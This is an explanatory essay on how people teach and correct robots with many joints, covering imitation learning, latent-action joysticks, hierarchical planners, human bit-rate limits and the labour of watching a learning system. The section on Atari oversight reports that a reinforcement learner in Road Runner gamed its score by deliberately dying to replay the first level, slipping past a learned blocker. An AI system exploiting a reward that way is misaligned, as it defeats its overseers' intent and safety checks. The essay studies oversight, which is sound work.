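# Human supervision of high-dimensional action spaces, and intervention through hierarchical planners

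## What a human supervisor of a robot is asked to do

A person supervising a robot teaches it a task, usually by performing the task, and steps in when the robot performs it badly. Both are fairly natural in a car. A computer records how the driver turns the wheel and presses the pedal, and when the computer later drives by itself, the driver can take over with the same wheel. A humanoid robot is harder to teach or correct because it has several dozen motors that all need commands at once, many times a second, and a person working at that level has to supply every command. Some roboticists therefore divide the robot's software into two parts. One part decides what to do next, in a few variables or in words, and the other turns that decision into motor commands. The person deals only with the first part. Both the difficulty and this remedy depend on a few claims, any of which could be false.

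### Commands, policies and demonstrations

A robot's *action space* is the set of all commands it can receive at one moment, and the dimension of that space is how many numbers each command contains. *I3L* (2026), a study of robots that learn from human corrections, describes the commands for two robots. A command for the Franka, a single arm, has eight numbers, which set the target angles of seven joints and open or close the gripper. A command for the R1 Pro, a two-armed robot on a mobile base, has 23, of which three move the base, four the torso, seven each arm and one each gripper. Humanoids need more, and the two in *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) have 44 and 55 *degrees of freedom* (independent ways of moving, usually one per joint). A simulated car needs only two numbers, for steering and acceleration.

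The *policy* is the rule that picks the command, and in current robots it is usually a neural network. At each step it takes in an observation, such as a camera image and the current joint angles, and returns an action. Formally, a policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s.

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task through the robot's own controls or an equivalent. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe it as a list of pairs, each holding a state and the action the demonstrator took there. The action is harder to record for a humanoid because the person's joints differ from the robot's. In *HumDex* (Heng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the operator wears 15 motion trackers on the body and sensor gloves on the hands. Software then *retargets* the motion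 by looking for the robot pose whose limb orientations, and whose hand and other key positions relative to the pelvis, best match the person's. A small neural network converts the positions of five fingertips into 20 joint angles for each robot hand. Each action has 75 numbers, 35 for the body and 40 for the hands. A separate controller, trained beforehand, balances the robot, so the operator does not have to. Recording 60 attempts at hanging up a towel took 53 minutes, 50 of the attempts succeeded, and the policy that learned from them hung up the towel in 19 of 30 trials.

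The most direct way for a policy to learn from such recordings is *behaviour cloning*, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) defines as directly replicating the desired behaviour, as opposed to working out the hidden aims behind it. The network predicts an action from each recorded observation, and training moves the prediction towards what the person did. Zhang and colleagues mention a quadrotor that learned to follow forest trails this way. Its training images came from cameras on a hiker, and the label for each image was the direction the hiker walked.

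### Drift, and two ways of correcting it

Recordings of a competent person contain only the situations that a competent person gets into. A cloned policy makes a small error, reaches a state the demonstrator never visited, and makes a larger error because it has nothing to copy there. This mismatch is usually called *covariate shift*. It is a failure of *coverage*, meaning that the training data poorly represent the situations the policy will encounter.

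Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, encountered the problem in two video games. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped while still some distance from an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, a position absent from its training data. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated the steering, a single number that the learned controller updated five times a second. Training on more of the person's laps did not make the cloned policy fall off the track less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake.

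Their remedy, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), collects data where the learner goes:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it visits.
3. For each of those states, obtain the action that the expert would have taken.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, retrain, and return to step 2.

In step 2 the expert may keep partial control. In round i the system carries out the expert's action with probability βᵢ and the learner's otherwise, and βᵢ shrinks towards zero over the rounds. In the simplest version, the expert drives in the first round and the learner drives in all later rounds. In the kart experiment, each round was one lap of about 1,000 data points. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never after 15. Ross and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the learner's mistakes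 need not compound over a long task as a cloned policy's can.

Step 3 is hard for a person. In the simplest version, the expert turns the wheel but the car does not respond. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds. When it doesn't respond, or when control switches back and forth between them and the learner, they perceive a lag and begin to steer differently, which makes the labels worse. According to the survey *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation* (2025), relabelling every sample would also be too much work for a human, so the expert in DAgger has usually been another algorithm, at least in robotics.

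*HG-DAgger*, or human-gated DAgger, leaves the decision about control to the human. The learner drives and the human watches. On judging the situation unsafe, the human takes over, steers back to safety with nobody else touching the controls, and then hands back. Kelly and colleagues write the action that the vehicle carries out as

g · (human's action) + (1 − g) · (learner's action),

where g is 1 while the human judges the state unsafe and 0 otherwise. Only the stretches with g = 1 go into the training data, so the learner gets examples of recovery from the kind of trouble it gets itself into.

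Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. The human took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Each method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labelled steps, and added at most 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. Over 5,000 recorded steps of test driving, behaviour cloning left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger had no departures or collisions. Kelly and colleagues consider this too little driving to support firm conclusions. They add in a footnote that the method does not suit tasks in which the human cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it.

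DAgger and its descendants belong to *interactive imitation learning*. In *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) define this as learning in which people occasionally give feedback while the robot is running, and the robot's behaviour improves as a result. *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation* distinguishes two forms of feedback. Corrective feedback is given in the action space, where the teacher replaces or adjusts the robot's action. Evaluative feedback judges how well the robot did, for example through a score or a choice between two attempts, and leaves the robot to find the better action.

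In an *intervention*, a person overrides or corrects the system while it runs. To do this, the person has to watch constantly, guess where the robot is heading, and act at once. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, call this "a significant cognitive burden" when describing earlier methods for tasks like driving a simulated car with a gamepad. Their method makes watching easier by drawing the car's predicted path on the screen, but it still assumes that the expert always knows the best correction and performs it accurately.

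In *ROVE* (2026), taking over control of a humanoid robot with a 50-dimensional action space requires two people. The supervisor pauses the policy when they see a failure coming. An operator in a motion-capture suit and virtual-reality headset then matches the robot's pose as closely as possible, including the fingers. The supervisor switches control to the operator, and a filter smooths out any remaining mismatch so that the joints do not jerk. The operator continues from this near-failure position until the task is done. Imitating all of the resulting corrections, as HG-DAgger does, worked badly in this setting.

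### Ninety thousand numbers

Take a humanoid with 50 command dimensions, give it a new command 30 times a second, and set it a task that lasts 60 seconds, such as wiping the writing off a whiteboard. One attempt then consists of

50 × 30 × 60 = 90,000 numbers.

The machine is hypothetical, but 50 is a typical figure. It is the same as the one in *ROVE* and falls between those of the two humanoids above, 44 and 55. For comparison, a minute of Super Tux Kart, at five steering values a second, comes to 300 numbers. A minute in the simulator that Cai and colleagues used, with two controls and ten steps a second, comes to 1,200. Heng and colleagues recorded sixty demonstrations for each of their tasks, and the same number for the whiteboard task would contain 5.4 million numbers.

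A robot that touches things generally has to adjust faster than a few times a second. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) reports a study in which six people remotely operated a pair of robot arms, with the controls updating either 50 times a second or five. At the slower rate, threading a cable tie took 33 seconds on average instead of 20, and separating two plastic cups took 16 instead of 10. Overall, the slower rate lengthened the work by 62%. Both tasks need millimetre precision, however, and wiping a board is more forgiving.

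A person in a motion-capture suit produces the 90,000 numbers by moving, without thinking about individual values. Correcting the robot is harder than demonstrating the task. If the eraser starts to slip at second 40, the person has to produce 50 numbers that fit the robot's posture at that instant, and another 1,500 within the following second.

### The argument and the proposal

The case against direct supervision of such a robot has three premises.

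1. Supervision must be given in the policy's own action space.
2. A person can specify or judge only a limited number of simultaneous controls.
3. The number of demonstrations that a policy needs grows with the dimension of its action space.

If all three hold, then direct supervision stops being practical once the dimension is high enough.

Premise 1 describes how behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger work, since the robot learns which actions to take and the teacher must therefore provide actions. *R2BC* (2025), on teaching teams of robots, states nearly the same thing as premise 2. It observes that the degrees of freedom of a whole team often exceed "what one human can control at once", and has the person demonstrate for one robot at a time. For premise 3, *Interactive imitation learning for dexterous robotic manipulation* claims that the demand for data grows exponentially, but the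 argument only requires that it grow beyond what people can record.

Premises 2 and 3 are separate objections. Under premise 2, a person may be unable to give even a single correction, however few the robot needs. Premise 3 would be a problem even if every demonstration were easy to give, because the robot would need too many of them. Both objections also depend on premise 1. If a person can usefully supervise the robot in terms other than its 50 joint commands, neither objection rules out human supervision, and the proposal relies on this possibility.

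The proposal replaces a *flat* policy, which goes straight from observation to full command, with a *hierarchical* one. The upper level, or *planner*, chooses what to do next and expresses that choice in a few variables or in words. The lower level, or *controller*, turns the choice into full commands many times a second. *HuGo* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for a humanoid, in which a high-level policy issues a command at every step and a low-level policy, which the designers leave unchanged, carries it out. Zhang and colleagues describe a version for learning from people, in which the upper level picks a goal and the lower level picks an action based on that goal.

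4. A few variables suffice to decide what to do.
5. People can judge and correct those variables.
6. The controller carries them out acceptably.

From these it follows that a person can supervise the robot by supervising its planner.

At the whiteboard, the planner might send the controller a target position for the eraser once a second. Each target is three numbers, which makes 180 over the minute, compared with 90,000. A person who sees the robot heading for a clean patch can move the target to the writing, or say "further left", and leave the shoulder, waist and fingers to the controller. This is a *plan-level* intervention, whereas taking over the joints through the motion-capture suit is an *action-level* one.

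The proposal fails if any one of its premises fails. Three coordinates don't specify how hard to press, so if pressure decides whether the ink comes off, the supervisor has no way to correct it. Having only three numbers to look at doesn't help a supervisor who cannot tell a good target from a bad one. There is also always some *tracking error*, the difference between what the planner specified and what the controller achieved. The supervisor can put the target exactly on the writing and the eraser can still pass a centimetre in front of the board.

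## What counts as a dimension of action

Under Premise 1, a person must supervise a policy in the policy's own action space. For the whiteboard robot, that means supervising 50 numbers at a time, because each command contains 50 numbers. Wiping a board takes far fewer numbers to describe. People who call a robot high-dimensional may mean that it has many joints, that its task involves many quantities, that its movements vary in many independent ways, or that it makes many decisions in a row. These counts can differ greatly for the same robot doing the same job.

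### Joints, tasks, behaviour and time

The number of joints in a robot may differ from the number of dimensions in its command. *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang et al., 2024) simulates a humanoid with two dexterous hands that has 75 degrees of freedom but only 61 motors. Six of the 14 extra degrees are the position and orientation of the whole body, which no motor sets directly. The other eight are in the hands.

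Task variables are the quantities that determine whether the job gets done. For wiping a whiteboard, these are the eraser's position and how hard it presses. In general, a rigid object has six, three for position and three for orientation.

The *effective dimension* is the number of independent quantities that vary in the behaviour a task needs. While the robot wipes, its fingers keep the same grip and its legs hardly move, so many of the 50 numbers stay almost constant. Others change together, as the shoulder and elbow do when the arm reaches out.

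Finally, time adds dimensions. The whiteboard robot's 90,000 numbers come from 1,800 consecutive commands, and *Neural bases of hand synergies*, a review of how people coordinate their fingers, notes that redundancy grows "almost without limits" once movement over time is included. But what counts as one decision is partly a design choice. In *OpenHLM*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a humanoid policy that outputs 50 commands at once. The robot carries out up to 25 of them, at 30 a second, before the policy computes again, so the policy can make as few as 72 decisions a minute instead of 1,800. Deciding less often is also part of the appeal of a separate planner.

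### The spare joint in a seven-joint arm

An arm has *redundancy* when it has more joints than the task has variables. Take an arm with seven joints, like the Franka, and ask it to put its hand at a given position and orientation. Write q for the seven joint angles and x for the six numbers of the hand's pose. For small movements,

Δx = J(q) Δq,

where J(q) is a table of six rows and seven columns that gives the effect of each joint on each pose number. Holding the hand still means Δx = 0, which is six equations in seven unknowns. Except in a few special postures, the solutions form a line, so 7 − 6 = 1 dimension remains free. The human arm has the same freedom: with the palm flat on a table, the elbow can still swing up and down. If the hand holds a round eraser, its rotation about its own axis doesn't matter either, and two dimensions are free.

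A supervisor who specifies the hand's pose therefore leaves the elbow to the software. This saves effort, and the elbow's position usually doesn't matter, but a supervisor who can only move the hand cannot keep the elbow away from a bystander.

### How many ways a hand moves

People solve the same problem every time they move. *Analysis of hand synergies in healthy subjects during bimanual manipulation* traces it to the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein, who pointed out that a body can perform one task in infinitely many ways. A *synergy* is a pattern of several joints moving together, which reduces the number of ways to choose from.

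In *Postural Hand Synergies for Tool Use*, Santello, Flanders and Soechting (1998) asked people to shape the right hand as if to grasp and use familiar objects, and measured 15 joint angles of the fingers and thumb. They then applied principal components analysis, which finds the combination of joint angles along which the recorded postures vary most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first two components explained more than 80% of the variance across 57 imagined objects.

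Two sliders would not be enough to control a hand. The remaining components are small, but they matter more when the hand uses an object than when it only grasps one. In *Kinematic hand synergies differ between reach-and-grasp and functional object manipulation*, West and Hogan (2025) used a glove to measure 23 joint angles in seven adults, who first picked up tools and then used them to install a bundle of electrical cables. To explain at least 90% of the variance, with any further component adding less than 5%, West and Hogan needed an average of 3.5 components for grasping and 5.6 for use. The grasping components explained only 44% of the variance when people drove screws and 55% when they fastened zip ties, while components fitted to those actions explained 92%. Using scissors took no more components than grasping them, probably because the handles hold the fingers in place. West and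 Hogan agree with earlier work that the small components have structure and are not just measurement noise.

The effective dimension is therefore a property of a set of behaviours rather than of the hand, and it also depends on whose behaviours are in the set. In *Quantitative Investigation of Hand Grasp Functionality*, two components explained 79% of the variance in a varied set of grasps when each person's data was analysed separately. In an earlier analysis by the same group, which pooled everyone's data, the figure was below 65%. Variance is also an imperfect guide to what a supervisor needs to control, because loosening the fingers by a few degrees barely changes the percentages but can make the hand drop the eraser.

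### Steering seven joints with two numbers

Many people with disabilities who use a robot arm control it with a joystick, which supplies two numbers where the arm needs seven. Existing arms get round this with modes. The joystick moves the hand horizontally in one mode and tilts it in another, and the user keeps switching. Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, train a network to convert the two numbers into seven. They call the two numbers a *latent action*, and the method works as follows:

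1. Someone guides the arm by hand through related tasks while the robot records its joint angles s and joint velocities a.
2. One network, the encoder, compresses each pair (s, a) into two numbers z. Another, the decoder φ, reconstructs the velocities from z and s. Training reduces the error ‖a − φ(z, s)‖², and an extra penalty on the spread of z discourages sudden lurches when the joystick moves slightly.
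3. The researchers line up the two numbers with the joystick's axes.
4. In use, the joystick's position becomes z, and the arm moves with velocities φ(z, s).

The decoder needs s because the same push should mean different things at different moments. Pressing down might pour when the gripper holds a glass, but an empty gripper has nothing to pour. In one simulation, a five-joint arm controlled by a single number had to follow a wave. The networks that used s had 1.4% and 3.7% of the reconstruction error of principal components analysis, while those without s did about as badly as principal components analysis. Principal components are fixed directions, but the direction along a wave keeps changing. A behaviour that needs several fixed components may need only one number at any moment, so the hand studies could be overstating the effective dimension.

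In a cooking test, eleven people used the arm to pour and stir ingredients. With the standard interface, they used two joysticks and a button to set the six numbers of the hand's motion. With latent actions, they used one joystick, and the network behind it had trained on less than seven minutes of demonstrations. People finished sooner with latent actions, used the joystick less and reported less effort. But they did not clearly prefer latent actions, and said they enjoyed the greater freedom of the standard interface. One participant accidentally turned the arm upside down while pouring flour and could not turn it back, because no demonstration had covered that posture. In a separate eating test, ten other people brought a fork to the right morsel in 44 of 50 trials, more often than users of earlier assistance methods. The results for those methods came from an existing dataset with different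 participants, which makes this comparison weaker than the cooking one.

Latent actions also turned out to be imprecise on their own. Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, added a robot that guesses the user's goal and helps. The arm carries out

(1 − α) · (user's action) + α · (robot's action),

which resembles HG-DAgger's rule, except that α can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Ten students who cut tofu and assembled a dessert worked fastest with latent actions and this help combined. Two disabled adults who use assistive devices at meals also ate faster and more accurately with latent actions than with modes.

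When a simulated user led the arm towards one cup and then changed their mind, the robot had become so confident that the user wanted the first cup that no joystick position would take the arm to the other. Losey and colleagues fixed this by training the decoder to keep its possible motions varied. Without such a fix, a compressed interface can leave a person unable to correct a robot that is confident about the wrong goal.

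Someone also has to supply motions of the whole arm before they can be compressed. It is easy enough to push a seven-joint arm around by hand, but hard to move every joint of a humanoid that way. *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (2021) drops this requirement and trains the decoder on varied motions involving the objects around the robot, though still for an arm. The joystick makes each command smaller, but the user still steers continuously and has to choose just as often.

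### Correcting the result instead of the command

A teacher can also say what should happen and leave the robot to work out the command. Jauhri, Celemin and Kober (2020), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space*, do this with a method they call TIPS:

1. The robot first tries random actions and learns a model f(s, a) that predicts the next state.
2. The policy then runs while a person watches. At any moment the person can press a key to say that some quantity, such as the hand's height, should go up or down. This gives h = +1 or −1, and h = 0 means no feedback.
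3. The software sets a desired state, s + h · e, where e is a fixed step size.
4. It samples many possible actions, predicts the result of each with f, and picks the one whose result comes closest to the desired state.
5. The robot carries out that action immediately, and the pair of state and action joins the training data.

The person can comment on some of the state's variables and leave out the rest. This suits a redundant arm, because the person doesn't have to comment on the elbow.

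In 22 sets of trials, beginners used TIPS and a similar method to teach three simulated tasks. In the similar method, the same kind of key press adjusts the action rather than the state. TIPS was quicker for teaching pole balancing on a cart and reaching with a simulated arm, and ratings of mental demand were about 40% lower for the pole and 16% lower for the arm. For landing a spacecraft, TIPS gave no better final performance, mental demand was the same, and frustration was somewhat higher. People stopped the lander crashing but couldn't teach it to land, so it drifted out of the frame. A teacher can easily say which way a pole should tip, but most of the difficulty of landing is knowing what state the lander should be in next.

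Jauhri and colleagues also taught a real robot arm to draw letters on a whiteboard with a laser pointer. The teacher corrected the position of the dot, and the robot worked out how to move two of its joints. Each letter took about seven minutes. Jauhri and colleagues did not compare this with other methods.

None of these tasks had more than two action dimensions, which is a serious limit because of step 4. The robot experiments used 1,000 samples per correction, enough to try about 32 values for each of two joints. With 50 joints, trying just two values for each would require 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Jauhri and colleagues say that larger action spaces need a more efficient way to pick the action.

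Taken literally, premise 1 is false, because people have steered and taught robots without supplying joint commands. Those commands still have to come from either a decoder trained on similar motions or a model that predicts the robot's behaviour well enough. This has worked in experiments with seven joints using latent actions and two using TIPS, far fewer joints than a humanoid has.

### Whether the size of the command matters by itself

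Designers can choose how many numbers a command contains. Hu and colleagues have the most direct evidence from a real humanoid on whether this choice affects learning when the behaviour stays the same. Their policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes in images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Operators in motion-capture gear demonstrated four tasks, such as moving a can to a mat and dropping a bottle into a pedal bin.

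In one version, software converted the operator's movement into robot joint angles before recording it. Each command had 32 numbers, 29 for the joints and three for the body's tilt and turning speed. The other version recorded the movement as a human body pose, which took 81 numbers. Trained on the same number of demonstrations, the 32-number policy completed 88% of the task steps on average, and the 81-number policy completed 75%. The 81-number policy sometimes raised the robot's heel but not its toes, so the foot could not press the pedal. It also sometimes walked too close to the table and knocked the can over. Neither mistake occurred in the demonstrations. Hu and colleagues blame the redundancy of the 81 coordinates.

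This comparison usefully holds the effective dimension nearly constant, since people perform the same tasks with the same equipment in both versions. But the numbers differ in kind as well as quantity, because the 81-number policy predicts the pose of a human body, which still has to be translated for the robot. The pretrained model may also confound the comparison. Its action layers hold 32 numbers, so the smaller command, with two grippers added, needed only two new entries, while the larger one needed about fifty. Hu and colleagues found that completely resetting those layers made little difference to the smaller version, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out for the larger one. Each policy also had only five attempts per task.

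Fewer numbers are not always better, either. Hu and colleagues also compared three ways of controlling the robot remotely, with 40 demonstrations per task for each. The figures are average progress over five attempts:

| What the operator controls | Numbers per command | Can to mat | Cup to lower shelf | Bottle into pedal bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm and waist joints, body height, walking velocity | 21 | 67% | 93% | impossible |
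| Head and wrist poses, walking velocity | 24 | 40% | impossible | impossible |
| All joints | 32 | 87% | 80% | 85% |

The 21-number interface did well with the cup, but with only five attempts, its lead over the full interface could easily be chance. It could not operate the pedal bin at all because it has no command for a foot, and more operator skill or data would not change that.

The older test in *HumanoidBench* better isolates the effect of the command's size. Sferrazza and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk, a task that hardly requires hands. They fixed the 42 hand commands at zero, which cut the action space from 61 dimensions to 19, but kept the weight of the hands and all 151 numbers that the policy observes. The robot learned much faster with 19 dimensions, and the researchers conclude that most of the difficulty caused by adding hands comes from the larger action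 space.

However, the robot was learning by *reinforcement learning*, trying actions and receiving a score, with no human teacher. Such a learner has to discover that its fingers are irrelevant, and moving them while it experiments can disturb its balance. Someone demonstrating a walk would keep their hands still, so a policy cloned from the recording would have 42 nearly constant numbers to copy.

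## How much one person can specify and watch at once

Under Premise 2, a person can specify or judge only a limited number of simultaneous controls. But supervising a robot involves three jobs, and a person may be good at one and poor at another. For example, someone demonstrating how to wipe a whiteboard (1) produces commands, while someone watching the robot wipe it has to (2) notice that the eraser is about to slip and (3) work out what the robot should do instead.

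### Ten bits a second

In the early 1950s, soon after Claude Shannon founded information theory, psychologists began to measure how fast people produce commands. One *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among 32 such options takes five bits. William Hick had people press the key that matched whichever lamp lit up, and he varied the number of lamps from two to ten. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each doubling of the number of lamps added about the same delay.

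Paul Fitts did something similar for movement. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* explains, he expressed the difficulty of reaching a target in bits and divided it by the time people took, which gave him a rate in bits per second. *Fitts's law*, in its original form, is

T = a + b · log₂(2D / W),

where T is the time a movement takes, D the distance to the target and W the target's width. The logarithm is the difficulty in bits, b is the time per bit, and a is a fixed delay. Suppose a person has to move an eraser 40 cm to a patch of writing 5 cm wide. The difficulty is log₂(80/5) = 4 bits, and at a tenth of a second per bit the movement takes 0.4 seconds plus the fixed delay. If the patch is half as wide, the movement takes another tenth of a second.

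Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected rates like these for twelve activities and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They define the information in a person's actions as

I = H(A) − H(A | C).

H(A) is the uncertainty about which action comes next, and H(A | C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything that has happened so far. Subtracting H(A | C) from H(A) removes noise, such as whether a keystroke lasted 91 or 92 milliseconds.

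A fast typist produces two words a second, or 10 bits per second at five characters per word and one bit per character. A character carries only about one bit because English is predictable, and typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Fitts's practised subjects reached 10 to 12 bits per second in short bursts, and experiments like Hick's gave about 5. Professional players of the game StarCraft make up to 1,000 key presses a minute at the height of a battle, but many repeat the same order, and a generous count gives the players about 17 bits per second. The highest figures, roughly 30 to 50 bits per second, are for reading, speech and recognising objects. Zheng and Meister say that many of their numbers are rough estimates and some are probably reliable only to within a factor of two.

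### The whiteboard at 7,500 bits a second

The whiteboard robot needs 50 numbers 30 times a second. Assume that each number takes five bits, which is enough to set a joint with a range of 160 degrees to the nearest 5 degrees. The commands then amount to

50 × 30 × 5 = 7,500 bits per second,

or 750 times the rate that Zheng and Meister estimate for a person. Someone who chose every value deliberately would need twelve and a half hours to specify one minute of wiping. Yet Heng and colleagues' operator got through 60 attempts in under an hour, with even more numbers in each action.

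Part of the discrepancy comes from treating the numbers as independent. Zheng and Meister warn against the same mistake with typing, where counting the keys would greatly overestimate the information in each keystroke. The robot's commands are also predictable, since joints move together and hardly change in a thirtieth of a second. If wiping varied in only six independent ways, and each needed a new five-bit value three times a second, the total would be 90 bits per second. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that correlation alone doesn't explain the whole discrepancy.

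People don't choose their joint angles one by one. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of a skilled Rubik's cube solver, who decides which face to turn next, perhaps a few times a second. Trained movements, reflexes, touch and the mechanics of the cube guide the fingers, and Zheng and Meister's measure doesn't count these separately. According to *Coordinative structures as scale-free networks*, the body has about 600 muscles and 100 mechanical degrees of freedom, but four to eight muscle synergies account for most of the variation in muscle activity across many tasks.

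Matt Angle of Paradromics, a brain implant company, makes the same point in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He takes 14 major groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions, and samples them ten times a second. Even this coarse description of a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. Angle has a commercial interest in high data rates, but anyone can check his arithmetic. By the method that gave 7,500 for the robot, a person walking across a room exceeds 10 bits per second.

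The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". For conscious tasks, however, he found the argument "pretty airtight". He and J. A. Pruszynski later published an article in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

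Even for conscious tasks, the rate at which people process information can differ from 10 bits per second. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), people responded to a sequence of stimuli, and each additional bit of surprise slowed them by 32 milliseconds. That corresponds to about 31 bits per second, six times the rate in experiments like Hick's. Reaction times also differed between sequences even when every step carried the same amount of information.

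The limit for a supervisor depends mainly on the interface. A motion-capture suit lets the operator use a lifetime of practice at moving a body, if the robot's body is similar enough. Fifty sliders on a screen would not draw on that practice, and setting them all once, at 5 bits each, takes 50 × 5 = 250 bits, or 25 seconds at 10 bits per second. The robot needs 750 commands in that time. The device matters a lot even with a single pointer. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports about 5 to 6 bits per second for a mouse and less than half a bit per second for a brain–computer interface.

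Supervising a planner looks feasible by this measure, but not by a wide margin. A target of three numbers at five bits each, set once a second, comes to 15 bits per second. A person would struggle to choose every target from scratch at that rate. They can manage if the planner proposes sensible targets and they mostly watch, changing one only now and then.

### Four hours of Pong

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured what it takes to watch a learning system closely enough to stop every serious mistake. Their system learned Atari video games by reinforcement learning, and they picked an outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. The method has three stages:

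1. A person watches every frame of the slowed-down game and sees the action that the system is about to take. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the system receives a penalty.
2. A neural network, the Blocker, learns from these decisions which actions to block.
3. The Blocker takes over from the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

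The person supervised the system for about four and a half hours. The system then learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, deaths continued, but oversight cut the rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

An earlier version of the Blocker had failed badly in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level, which can earn more points than moving on to the second. After 16 million frames, the system learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait to be killed, and the Blocker did not classify this as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues reviewed the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker and found mistakes in the human labels. Correcting them took 20 minutes, and the retrained Blocker let through only a twentieth as many deaths.

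Two of the researchers served as the overseers. They had slowed the game down and knew exactly what to look for, but they still made enough labelling mistakes to matter.

To estimate the labour needed for harder tasks, Saunders and colleagues use the formula

C = t × ρ × N.

The time a person spends watching is C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time they need for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about four and a half hours, close to the four hours the person actually spent.

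These numbers were so low because an untrained agent often attempts catastrophes in Pong. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. Had ρ started at that level, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching around the clock. It would still have taken two weeks at a tenth of a second per observation, which Saunders and colleagues treat as a lower limit. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall off, they estimate at least a year. They conclude that their version of the method would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to more complex environments.

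Atari players use a joystick and a button, so the number of action dimensions cannot explain how much labor this oversight takes. The overseer made one yes-or-no decision every 0.8 seconds, which is at most 1.25 bits per second, well below what people can produce. Watching takes a lot of labor because serious mistakes are rare, and it takes more as the system improves. Replacing a humanoid's 50 joint commands with three target coordinates would not reduce that labor.

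The person also can't stop watching once the system seems safe. Long after it had mastered Pong, the system still attempted a catastrophe about once every hundred games, because it kept forgetting how bad the outcome was. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both its learning and the randomness in its choices.

### What watchers miss

People become less attentive during long periods without incident. In a classic experiment that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and had to report an occasional double step. They missed more of the double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*, and it is a problem when a person has to catch a robot's rare failures over a whole shift. Saunders and colleagues' figure of 110 days does not account for the watcher getting tired.

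People also see less of a scene than they think. Zheng and Meister point out that vision loses sharpness and colour a few degrees from where the eyes are pointing, and that people may overlook things they aren't attending to. A larger robot body could therefore be harder to watch, even if the number of commands makes no difference. When Hu and colleagues' humanoid used a pedal bin, a supervisor looking at the bottle could easily have missed that the robot's toes were still on the floor.

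People may also be slower to notice rare events because they don't expect them. A failure that happens once in a thousand steps carries about 10 bits of surprise. If each bit added 32 milliseconds, as in *Human information processing in complex networks*, the surprise alone would delay the response by about a third of a second, or ten commands for the whiteboard robot. This is only a rough estimate because the experiment used ordinary sequences of stimuli, not rare failures.

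Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the person rest while the system is far from any danger, and calling them back when it approaches something new. But the software that decides when to call them back must never overlook a new kind of danger, because otherwise nobody will be watching when the mistake happens.

### Knowing what to do instead

In the Atari experiments, the overseer had to do little more than notice a problem, because Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. To keep the paddle out of the forbidden zone, the overseer only had to move it up, which took no skill at the game. The researchers contrast this with losing a point in Pong, where the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier and the point can't be saved by the time the ball is about to pass the paddle.

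A robot erasing a board can move its arm wrongly or stand in the wrong place. If the eraser drifts away from the writing, the supervisor can push it back. If the robot is standing too far from the board to reach the top corner, no arm movement will help, and the right correction is a step forward. A supervisor who notices the problem only when the arm is fully stretched has to work out the cause. The people who tried to teach Jauhri and colleagues' simulated spacecraft to land had a similar difficulty.

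Choosing a correction also takes time. By Hick's result, picking one of eight equally likely corrections requires three bits, which takes 0.6 seconds at 5 bits per second. The whiteboard robot needs 18 commands in that time. This assumes the supervisor has practised the responses and only has to select one. Comparing corrections by imagining their consequences takes longer, because people do so one correction at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider moves in sequence, although examining several lines at once would give a player a powerful advantage.

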